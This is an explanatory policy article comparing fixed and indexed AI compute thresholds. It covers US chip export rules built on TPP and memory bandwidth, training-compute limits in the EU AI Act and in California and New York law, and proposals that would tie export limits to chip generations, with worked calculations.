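# Should AI Compute Thresholds Follow Chip Generations? Fixed and Indexed Limits in Export Controls, Reporting Rules and Licensing

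## What the thresholds measure and how a new chip changes what they catch

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power at which a legal duty begins. The United States uses these thresholds to decide which artificial intelligence (AI) chips a company needs a licence to sell abroad. The European Union and California use them to decide which AI developers must assess their models for serious risks, publish safety plans or report accidents. Developers train a modern AI model by running an enormous volume of arithmetic over text, images and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers a little at each step. Computing power appeals to legislators because models that took more arithmetic to train have generally been more capable, and a developer can count the arithmetic before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

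Chips, however, get faster. Nvidia, the American company that sells most of the chips for this work, releases a new main design every year or two. A threshold that only the world's largest machines reached when officials set it can be reached by a fairly ordinary machine a few years later. Governments and their critics therefore disagree about whether thresholds should stay fixed or change as the hardware improves. How outdated a threshold becomes, and whether it ends up covering too much or too little, depends on what it measures.

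### Chips, clusters and training runs

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A total in FLOP is an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, is a speed, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. Legal texts sometimes use both side by side.

A single chip has a peak speed, which its maker prints on the data sheet. A cluster, meaning many chips wired together in one data center or across several, has a total speed, roughly the sum over its chips. A training run has a total of work, which builds up over weeks or months while the cluster operates. Two multiplications connect these quantities:

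- cluster speed = number of chips × peak speed of each chip
- run total = cluster speed × utilisation × running time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It always falls well short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Export licences have mostly depended on the speed of the chip. The chip is what crosses the border, and a laboratory can test it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls, made such testing a condition for certain sales to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test at least a sample from every shipment and confirm that the chips perform as the exporter stated.

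A limit on each chip does not restrict how many chips a buyer links together or rents. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export rules, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center abroad could therefore rent out chips to a customer who could not have bought them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricted such rentals with a threshold on the total speed that a data center supplies. Cluster speed can also trigger a reporting duty. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, told companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s and, separately, models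 trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A cluster at the first threshold, running at 40% utilisation, would take about 29 days to reach the second.

Duties on AI developers usually depend on the total FLOP used to train a model. A training-compute threshold is the total above which the model or its developer falls under those duties. For models that process text, developers can work out the total in advance with a standard estimate of about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of one) of training data. Two of the six operations compute the model's prediction, and four work out how to correct it. A model with one trillion parameters, all of them in use at every step, reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Outsiders have more difficulty estimating the total because the parameter count and the volume of data are often trade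 secrets, and border inspections don't reveal them.

Licensing proposals, which would require developers to get official permission or clearance before releasing a model, have tended to use the same measure. For instance, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to go through a federal testing programme before deployment.

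### How American rules score a chip

A chip has no single speed. It performs more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones, so a maker could quote several figures for the same product. Exporters told BIS that its first AI chip rule, of October 2022, left more than one way to do the sum. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau answered with a new score, total processing performance, or TPP:

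TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. An exporter calculates the score for every number format the chip supports and takes the highest result. The calculation must use the chip's "dense" speed. Many chips also have a mode that skips zeros, and Nvidia's advertised figures for that mode are twice as high, but they do not count towards the score.

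Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. AMD lists a 16-bit speed of about 1,300 trillion operations per second for its MI325X, for a TPP of about 20,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security named both chips as examples in January 2026, when it opened a route for some sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000. That limit is about 1% above the TPP of AMD's chip and about a third above that of Nvidia's.

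Because TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the operation, switching to shorter numbers does not raise a chip's score. A plain count of FLOP does not adjust for bit length, so a developer who trains in 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic can reach a given total in about half the time on the same machines.

If the rule limited only TPP, a company could split one large processor into several small ones, each below the limit, and reconnect them after the sale. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimetres. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Its "applicable" area includes only logic circuits made with modern three-dimensional transistors, so a maker cannot lower the score by adding cheap, older silicon. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a die area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance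 density is about 19.4. The 2023 rule places a data-center chip in its most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

Neither score measures memory. Memory bandwidth is how much data per second a chip can move to and from its memory, and for some work it matters more than arithmetic speed. When a trained model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token, which often limits how fast the chip can produce text. A rule with only a TPP limit would treat Nvidia's H200 the same as its predecessor, the H100, because their TPP is identical, even though the H200 has a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second and the H100 has 3,350.

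The January 2026 rule closes part of this gap with a second condition, that total memory bandwidth be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts bandwidth between the chip and its working memory, whether that memory is in the same package or elsewhere on the board. The only exception is memory the chip reaches over a link already counted as interconnect, meaning the connections that carry data between chips. The MI325X, at 6,000 gigabytes per second, is again only slightly below the limit.

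### One training run on three generations of chip

A chip generation is one of a chipmaker's successive main designs. Nvidia names its generations after scientists: Ampere, Hopper, Blackwell and now Rubin. A generation can include several products, such as Hopper's H100 and H200, so "one generation behind" does not always identify a single chip.

To see what a new generation does to a threshold, take a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in California's law, and suppose that a developer wants to finish it in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The number of chips is

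chips = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs about 396 trillion operations per second, or 3.08 × 10^21 over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds). Reaching 10^26 operations in that time would therefore take roughly 32,500 chips. The table repeats the calculation for the chips before and after the H100, using Nvidia's dense 16-bit speeds, and adds the electricity that the chips alone would draw at full rated power.

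| Chip | Generation and year of announcement | Peak speed, trillion FLOP/s | TPP | Chips for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere, 2020 | 312 | 4,992 | about 103,000 | 41 MW |
| H100 | Hopper, 2022 | 989.5 | 15,832 | about 32,500 | 23 MW |
| B200 | Blackwell, 2024 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 14,300 | 14 MW |

The chip counts depend partly on these assumptions. At 30% utilisation the H100 figure rises to about 43,000, at 50% it drops to 26,000, and a developer willing to wait 180 days needs half as many chips. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would also halve the count, if utilisation stayed the same. The ratio between generations doesn't change as long as the same assumptions apply to each. Two generations cut the number of chips by a factor of about seven.

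The cost of the run falls more slowly than the number of chips it needs, because a newer chip sells for more. The relevant measure is price-performance, the computing speed or work obtained per dollar. A B200 does the work of about 2.27 H100s, so the run is cheaper on B200s only if an hour on one costs less than 2.27 times an hour on an H100. Chipmakers have generally priced new designs so that large buyers get more computing per dollar, since few would switch otherwise, but they keep part of the gain and can keep more during a shortage. A threshold tied to peak speed would therefore move faster than one tied to price-performance.

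### Two kinds of ageing

The 10^26 threshold is fixed, but reaching it takes fewer chips as hardware improves. A run of that size would have required 103,000 of the best chips available in 2020, more than anyone then had in one place. With B200s, it takes 14,300. More developers therefore fall under the law each year, although its wording is no stricter. If legislators meant the threshold to cover only the few leading companies, it will gradually cover others some distance behind them.

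A fixed limit on chips has a different effect over time, because the best chips move further above it. The A100 scored 4% above the 4,800 line, the H100 more than three times the line, and the B200 seven and a half times. The best chip that a company may sell without a licence stays the same while its best product improves. A buyer limited to chips just under 4,800 would need about 107,000 for the 90-day run, while a competitor would need 14,300 B200s. This widening gap is the purpose of the control for a government that wants to hold a rival back, but it also means that each new design puts more of a chipmaker's catalogue out of foreign customers' reach. The calculation assumes that the buyer has no other supplier, which becomes less realistic as other countries' chips improve.

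Fixed chip limits can also catch more gaming and workstation chips over time. These graphics chips use much the same circuits as AI chips and they improve too, so a limit set above them one year can fall in the middle of their range a few years later. The Bureau of Industry and Security anticipated this in 2023 and added a note to the rule exempting certain chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers, saying the limits should not "increasingly control" such products over time. The exemption depends on a chip's purpose and leaves the numerical limits unchanged. Because purpose depends partly on how the maker describes the chip, the exemption is less precise than a performance score, but it does not go out of date as chips improve.

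A limit on cluster speed falls somewhere between. The November 2026 rule applies when a data center, or a group of linked ones, supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate to customers with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 2,400 A100s, 758 H100s or 333 B200s, and the B200s would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks. For all three chips, the limit equals 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, enough for about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, or about one forty-third of the run in the table. Each generation changes the size and price of the installation that crosses the limit. A data-center operator who stayed comfortably below it with several hundred Hopper chips could exceed it by replacing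 them one for one with Blackwells.

### The thresholds in force and the question in dispute

The main compute thresholds in force in December 2026 are these:

| Rule | What it counts | Number | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, 2023 | Chip | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a performance density of 5.92 | Exporter needs a licence for China and many other destinations |
| US review policy for China and Macau, January 2026 | Chip | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | BIS judges applications case by case, if the exporter meets further conditions, where it otherwise presumes refusal |
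| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Data center or linked data centers | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP for the customers concerned | Supplier of the chips needs a licence |
| EU AI Act | Training run | More than 10^25 FLOP | Law presumes "systemic risk"; developer must notify the European Commission and assess the model |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Training run | More than 10^26 FLOP | Developer must report serious safety incidents; the largest must also publish a safety framework |

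On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore writes "SI" in its November rule where its earlier rules have "AI". Elsewhere the term usually means a machine far more capable than any human, but in the export rules it is only a new label for AI, and the chips are the same.

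Every number in the table is a fixed threshold, which stays the same until an authority changes it. The alternative is an indexed threshold, which moves by a stated rule as some outside quantity changes. Supporters of indexing disagree about what that quantity should be. Some would keep export limits a set distance behind the newest American chips, while others would keep them just ahead of the best chips China can make. For training runs, some proposals would tie the threshold to the price of computing or the size of the largest runs. Other people doubt that a compute number should have such a central role.

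Much of the disagreement is about whether a threshold should mark an absolute danger or a relative position. If a certain amount of computing is enough to help design a weapon, it remains enough after Nvidia releases a faster chip, and a limit that rose with each generation would stop covering computing that is still dangerous. If the aim is to stay ahead of a competitor, the size of the lead matters, and a fixed limit will eventually set the wrong one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has given both kinds of reason. In 2023 it justified its controls by what advanced chips could contribute to weapons of mass destruction and high-tech surveillance. In January 2026 it wrote that its conditions on sales were meant to keep the buyer country's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities or supply. The 2023 reason favours a fixed threshold and the 2026 reason a moving one,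 and BIS now administers limits based on both.

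## The case for fixed numbers with a power to revise them

Most defenders of fixed thresholds would allow the number to change, but they want someone with legal authority to decide on each change, explain it and take the blame if it goes wrong. Most legislators who have written compute thresholds into law chose some version of this arrangement, though they differ considerably on who decides and how often.

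### Why write the number down

Companies settle the size of a large training run before it starts because they have to reserve the chips and the power. The preamble to the EU AI Act relies on this when it says that developers can know, before training ends, whether a model will cross the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, counts this early knowledge among the main attractions of training compute as a measure, since it lets a developer put security precautions in place for the run itself.

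An indexed threshold makes it harder for companies to plan. Suppose a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under a limit of 10^26, to start in spring and finish in autumn. If the limit changes every July and can go down, the developer has to forecast the index to know whether the run will stay under it. A chipmaker has to forecast further ahead, because it settles a design long before the first sale. The rule could reduce this problem by requiring each new value to be published a year in advance, so the need to plan is a better argument for slow, well-announced changes than for fixed numbers.

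Ease of enforcement is a stronger argument. A court can compare a developer's total with a number in a statute, but a formula adds quantities that the parties can dispute. One proposal would count "effective compute", meaning FLOP adjusted for better training methods, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law might then refer to 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency. Pistillo and colleagues object that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, and that any method requires choosing a performance test as a reference point. A developer facing a fine would have a strong reason to contest that choice.

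Fixed numbers are less exact than they look, because the industry has no standard method for counting training compute. The European total is supposed to include fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and the generation of artificial training data, so two honest engineers could arrive at different figures for the same model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on what companies report, with no independent technical means of checking it. But an indexed threshold would have the same problems, as well as others of its own.

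The argument that a danger stays the same however cheap chips become is strongest for specific dangers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. That is a thousandth of its general threshold, and about 33 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach it in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Cheaper hardware lets more laboratories train such models, but that is little reason to stop requiring reports on them. In comments on American investment rules, cited by Pistillo and colleagues, Sarah Bauerle Danzman and co-authors expected thresholds in fields like biosecurity to be "more static" than general ones because they mark an absolute level of risk. They also thought that protective measures could make such a threshold obsolete. For instance, a regulator might relax the number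 if DNA manufacturers reliably screened every order, a change that an index of chip speeds or prices would not capture.

A model's danger comes from what it can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. As training methods improve, developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a threshold meant to mark a constant level of danger would have to fall over time. This is a reason to revise the number, and a stronger reason not to index it to chip performance, which would raise it.

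Supporters also value that regulators must justify each change in public. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill in 2024, describes a revision that no formula could make. Regulators would set the threshold above the compute used for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and below the amount expected for its successor. They would have every model above the threshold tested for the ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or copy itself. If the tests found nothing dangerous, regulators would raise the threshold and repeat the process with the next wave of models. Crossing the threshold would lead only to testing, and any restriction would depend on the results. The scheme needs tests good enough to detect real dangers, and officials willing to refuse when developers press them to raise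 the threshold too soon.

### Who can change the training thresholds

Of the authorities with a training threshold in force, the European Commission has the widest power to change it. Article 51 of the EU AI Act contains the 10^25 FLOP presumption, and under its third paragraph the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can raise or lower the number by delegated act, a measure that changes details of an EU law without a new round of legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have three months to object and can extend that by another three.

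The Commission has not changed the threshold, which was still 10^25 in December 2026, more than two years after the law entered into force. Although the law says "shall", the words "when necessary" leave the judgment to the Commission, and Article 51 sets no date by which it must consider the question. Ansari calls the threshold static and contrasts it with the training compute of leading systems, which has doubled about every six months. At that pace the largest runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that covers only the very largest models when legislators write it will be only a tenth of the largest runs' compute less than two years later. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically.

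California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications as well as the original run. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the law's definitions still fit the technology and recommend any changes, but only the legislature can make them. By contrast, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have let a state agency update the compute threshold directly, as Pistillo and colleagues recount.

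New York's RAISE Act uses the same number. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, and both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and report every year. But the 10^26 figure is in the statute, so the legislature would ordinarily have to change it.

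The federal government briefly had a more flexible system. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and clusters companies had to report and to update the definitions "as needed on a regular basis". Until the Secretary acted, the figures in the order applied as interim thresholds, and the cluster threshold covered only clusters with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a reporting rule that kept the figures of 10^26 FLOP for models and 10^20 FLOP/s for clusters but raised the networking condition to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded clusters with slower links. BIS never finalized the rule, and the thresholds lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. BIS had used its power to revise the thresholds to propose a first adjustment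 within eleven months of the order, but because that power rested on an executive order, a later president could end it.

### Chip limits in statute: the Mast amendment

BIS's chip limits are exposed in the same way, because the bureau can change them by issuing a new rule. In June 2026 Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed putting similar limits into statute through the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sorts data-center chips into two classes by their total processing performance (TPP), their performance density and, for the wider class, how fast they move data.

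| Class | Chips in the class | Treatment of sales to China and other "countries of concern" |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | TPP of at least 4,800; or 2,400 with a performance density of 1.6; or 1,600 with a density of 3.2; or memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s, interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s, or 1,700 GB/s for the two together | Exporter needs a licence, and BIS must send Congress the application and supporting analysis 30 days before approving it |
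| Restricted | TPP of at least 21,000; or 1,600 with a performance density of 21; or any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that meets one of the TPP limits for covered chips | BIS must refuse every application |

The date test would have odd results for individual chips. Nvidia's H200 falls below the numerical limits for restricted chips and was on the market well before 2026, so BIS could license it. A chip launched in February 2026 with a TPP of 5,000 would be banned, although it has less than a third of the H200's score. The test makes more sense as a barrier to redesign. If the only ceiling were 21,000, a chipmaker could build a new product for China that scored 20,900 and improved on older chips in every respect the score leaves out, such as power consumption. With the date test, BIS could not license any new chip that scored 4,800 or more, and the fastest chips it could license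 for China would be those already on sale at the start of 2026. Because the date never moves, the selection of these older chips can only shrink as makers stop producing them.

Enforcing the date test would raise questions that a TPP limit does not. The amendment does not define "first marketed", so lawyers could argue over whether an old processor with faster memory attached is a new chip. Some new chips would also escape the ban. A new chip with a TPP below 1,600 and very fast memory would need a licence but would not count as restricted, because the date test does not use the bandwidth limits.

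Under the amendment, BIS could not change the numbers until 24 months after the Commerce Department gives Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan that must include an assessment of China's chip production. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the freeze has no fixed end date. If Congress passed the amendment in December 2026 and the department took six months to deliver the strategy, BIS could not adjust a number before June 2029. Even then, it would have to consult the relevant committees of Congress at least 30 days ahead, update the strategy and win a majority vote on an interagency export committee. The amendment also fixes the definitions of TPP and performance density as they stood on 1 January 2026, so BIS could not loosen the limits by changing how exporters calculate the scores.

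On a plain reading, the freeze would let BIS add chips to the covered class at any time but not remove any that meet the statutory numbers. The class includes every chip that BIS lists under its own control entries for advanced chips, and the amendment does not tie that part to the list as it stood on a particular date. BIS would also have to refuse all licences for covered chips until 14 days after the strategy reached Congress. This gives an administration that wants to sell chips a reason to submit the strategy quickly, but one that opposed sales could delay it to keep all those licences blocked.

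The White House had objected to this approach before. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that when an earlier chip-export bill of Mast's was before his committee in January 2026, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, endorsed a social-media post complaining that it "handicaps" the president's ability to position the United States against China. Mast replied that the bill supported limits Trump had already set. The disagreement is partly about which branch of government should decide, but Sacks's complaint also raises a real policy problem, because much of the case for fixed numbers rests on the power to correct them. The amendment would suspend that power for more than two years, during which only a new act of Congress could correct a mistake.

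Mast's limits, filed as an amendment to the defence bill, had not become law by early December 2026. Members had submitted more than 1,300 amendments, and the House Rules Committee allowed the House to consider only those on a list it drew up. Picon's *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill on 22 July, largely along party lines, and that it then met resistance in the Senate, where Democrats were protesting against the Iran war. The Senate's version has a related provision by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. According to Banks's announcement, reproduced in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), it would extend the ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months and require a strategy with the same title as Mast's. Congress had not enacted a final bill, so BIS could still revise its limits by rule.

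### Late revision and the yearly review

The main objection to relying on officials to revise thresholds is that they act late. The EU has not changed its number, and BIS has kept its 4,800 line since 2023 while Nvidia's best chips have risen much further above it. Exporters made similar complaints about American limits on computers in the 1990s. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Pistillo and colleagues quote, expect any precise compute threshold to cover both too much and too little soon after it takes effect.

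Defenders of fixed numbers reply that a deadline for review can prevent delay without leaving the decision to a formula. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists a duty to "periodically revisit controlled computing technologies" among five safeguards for any policy that governs AI through computing power. California's law sets a yearly date for such a review. A 2021 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, found that agencies were more likely to review a rule when they had a clear interval, such as "at least every X years". All the agencies surveyed reported that reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time, and more often where the underlying science or technology was changing. The agencies were judging their own work, and the study did not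 measure whether the improvements came in time, but its findings are relevant to compute thresholds because they also concern a changing technology.

The next table compares how quickly the threshold could change under each clause. The times for the EU and California are estimates based on their ordinary procedures.

| Clause | Who changes the number | Review date | Time needed for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
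| EU AI Act, Article 51 | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | None | Drafting time, then three to six months |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, after a recommendation | Every year, from January 2027 | About a year after the recommendation |
| New York RAISE Act | Legislature | Yearly report by the oversight office | At least part of a legislative session |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Secretary of Commerce | "As needed on a regular basis" | Eleven months to a first draft |
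| Mast amendment (not enacted) | BIS, with an interagency vote | None | 24 months after the strategy arrives |

If the Commission chose to begin a revision, it could finish within Nvidia's one-to-two-year chip cycle. California's procedure is slower than its yearly review suggests. Suppose a much faster chip goes on sale in February 2027, just after the department's first assessment. The department takes the chip into account in its next assessment, by January 2028. Legislators pass a bill that autumn, and the new number takes effect on 1 January 2029, as ordinary California statutes do. That is 23 months after the chip went on sale, and its successor may well be on the market by then. An urgent bill can take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds majority.

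Congress can let federal agencies act faster by authorising them to issue a rule first and take comments afterwards, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest for compute thresholds. BIS used an interim final rule of this type for its November 2026 controls on renting out chips. This approach weakens the public justification that supporters of fixed numbers value, because companies and critics see the reasoning only once the number is in force.

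A duty to review the threshold also does not require anyone to act on the review. California's department could recommend a new threshold every January, and the legislature could ignore it every year. A stricter clause would require the responsible body either to change the number or to publish its reasons for keeping it, so that leaving it unchanged would at least be a decision people could challenge.

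How much a delay in revising the number matters depends on what the number is for. If it marks a dangerous level of ability, a new chip generation doesn't change that level. Being one generation late means only that a run costs less than officials assumed and somewhat more developers can afford it, which a regulator can tolerate for a year or two. Delay matters much more for an export limit meant to keep a rival a set distance behind. If the intended lead is one or two generations, a limit that takes two years to revise can be wrong by as much as the whole lead.

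## The case for a limit set behind the best American chips

Several members of President Trump's administration have described the lead they want over China as a number of chip generations, or of places in a product range. In their view, China may buy an American chip once American customers have something better. They reason that the United States then keeps the fastest machines, while Chinese developers keep using American hardware and buy it from Nvidia rather than from Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. A limit that followed this reasoning would rise each time an American company released a new generation. BIS has not written such a limit, but in January 2026 it set a fixed one based on chips of the Hopper generation, one behind Nvidia's best.

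### From "fourth best" to the H200

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the best-known statement of the idea on CNBC on 15 July 2025, just after the administration agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a slowed-down Hopper chip for the Chinese market. According to Quartz, he said the United States would not sell China its "second best stuff" or even its "third best", but that "the fourth one down, we want to keep China using it". He also wanted to stay "one step ahead of what they can build" and to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them.

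These remarks describe two different limits, one based on a chip's rank among American products (fourth best) and the other on its lead over Chinese ones (one step ahead). Both limits may fall on the same chip in a given year, but if American chips improve faster than Chinese ones, the fourth-best American chip will end up several steps ahead of anything China makes.

David Sacks said on the same day that the United States should not sell China its best and latest chips. He called the H20 a "deprecated chip", meaning an outdated one, and wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei, according to *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025).

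Trump told reporters on 2 November 2025, according to Quartz, "We don't give (the Blackwell) chip to other people." Blackwell was then Nvidia's top generation. Two days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the restriction would expire. Heavey, Lawder and Chiacu of Reuters quoted him as saying that in "12 or 24 months" Blackwell might be "two, three, four (levels) down" Nvidia's range, and "at that point, they could be sold off". Of all these statements, Bessent's comes closest to a rolling limit, though it doesn't fix the delay or the number of levels.

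Nvidia has not argued for any particular lag. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered "I hope so someday" when asked on 31 October 2025 whether the company would sell Blackwell chips in China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Chief Still Hopes to Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, 2025). In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

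On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, as Boak reported in *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'* (2025). The United States would take 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was the best chip of the previous generation, Hopper, and had more than six times the TPP of the H20. In under five months the administration had gone from offering China the deliberately weakened H20 to offering it the H200, and it had published no principle to explain the change.

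### What the January 2026 rule requires

The rule that followed took effect on 15 January 2026. It requires a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Both limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X and a little further above those of Nvidia's H200. Nvidia's B200, the next chip up, has a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000. BIS could have set the TPP limit anywhere between 21,000 and 36,000 and still let in both chips it names, along with less advanced ones, while keeping out the B200.

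To get a licence for a chip below both limits, the exporter must also certify a list of other facts. An application that includes neither the certificate nor a promise to supply it before export returns to a presumption of refusal.

The condition with the most practical effect is a cap on quantity. For each product, the total TPP sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total TPP delivered to American customers for use in the United States. Every unit of a product has the same TPP, so China can receive at most one chip for every two delivered to those customers. The count runs from the product's American launch to the date of the application, which favours older chips. A company that had delivered a million H200s to American customers could send up to 500,000 to China even if those customers had since stopped ordering them.

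In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the eligible chips as those "commercially available in the United States" when it published the rule, but the binding text includes no such date. The cap partly makes up for this omission. A chip with no American sales has an allowance of zero, so a chipmaker cannot use this route for a product it sells only in China. The cap would still allow exports of a new chip just under the limits if it also sold in the United States, while Mast's date test would rule them out.

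Other conditions protect American supply and restrict who uses the chips. The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. It must also list any remote customers from China and seven other countries, and confirm that the chips are not for military use.

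The independent testing has to happen in the United States, and the new policy covers only exports from there. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each chip has to enter the United States on its way to China, and the government collects its 25% as a tariff on entry. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for shipments from third countries and for sales to Chinese companies' data centers outside China. A Chinese company may therefore get a licence for H200s in Shanghai more easily than for the same chips in Malaysia.

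The rule does not automatically change either limit when a better chip appears. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chip in January and is two behind with Rubin, but the TPP limit is still 21,000. BIS once raised the limit to the level of a particular generation, and moving it again would require another official decision.

### Writing the lag as a formula

A limit that kept moving could take this form:

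limit at time t = score of the best American chip on sale at time (t − lag)

With a lag of two years, the limit in December 2026 would be the score of the best chip on sale in December 2024. The rule could instead count the lag in generations and set the limit at the score of the chip one or two main designs earlier.

The choice matters most when progress is uneven. If American companies released nothing better for two years, a two-year lag would let the limit catch up with their best chip, and the lead would disappear. A limit that lags by a generation would not rise until the next generation launched, but somebody has to decide what counts as a generation. Lutnick's ranking would be the easiest to manipulate, because each model a chipmaker adds near the top of its range pushes the older ones down a place.

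The table applies lags of one and two generations to TPP, using an early data-center chip from each generation. Rubin's TPP of 140,000 is based on Nvidia's preliminary 8-bit speed of 17,500 trillion operations per second. The chip two generations behind Hopper is the V100 of 2017, which has a TPP of about 2,000.

| Newest generation | TPP | Limit, one generation back | Gap | Ratio | Limit, two generations back | Gap | Ratio |
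|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 15,832 | 4,992 | 10,840 | 3.2 | 2,000 | 13,832 | 7.9 |
| Blackwell | 36,000 | 15,832 | 20,168 | 2.3 | 4,992 | 31,008 | 7.2 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 36,000 | 104,000 | 3.9 | 15,832 | 124,168 | 8.8 |

Under a one-generation lag, the best chip China could buy would improve about sevenfold over two launches, from 4,992 to 36,000. America's lead, measured as a ratio, would vary between 2.3 and 3.9 with no clear trend, while the absolute gap would grow almost tenfold. A two-generation lag would roughly triple the ratio in the Blackwell row and more than double it in the others.

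If each generation multiplies the score by g, and the limit is set k generations back, the best American chip scores g^k times the limit. That ratio stays constant, but the absolute gap grows by a factor of g at each launch, so supporters can correctly call the lead growing while opponents call it frozen. The ratio is more useful for comparing two developers, because it gives the number of permitted chips a buyer needs to match one of the newest.

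It also depends on progress continuing. If the generation after Rubin were only one and a half times as fast as Rubin, a one-generation lag would let China buy chips two-thirds as fast as America's best.

Indexing by TPP can also overstate the gap between chip generations. TPP takes the highest result across number formats, and much of Rubin's gain is in short formats. Nvidia lists Rubin at 4,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, only 1.8 times the B200's speed, although its TPP is 3.9 times as high. A Chinese developer training in 16-bit arithmetic on B200s would therefore be much closer to an American doing the same on Rubin than the table suggests. For the B200 to qualify, BIS would also have to raise the memory bandwidth limit, not just the TPP limit.

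### What the buyer gains

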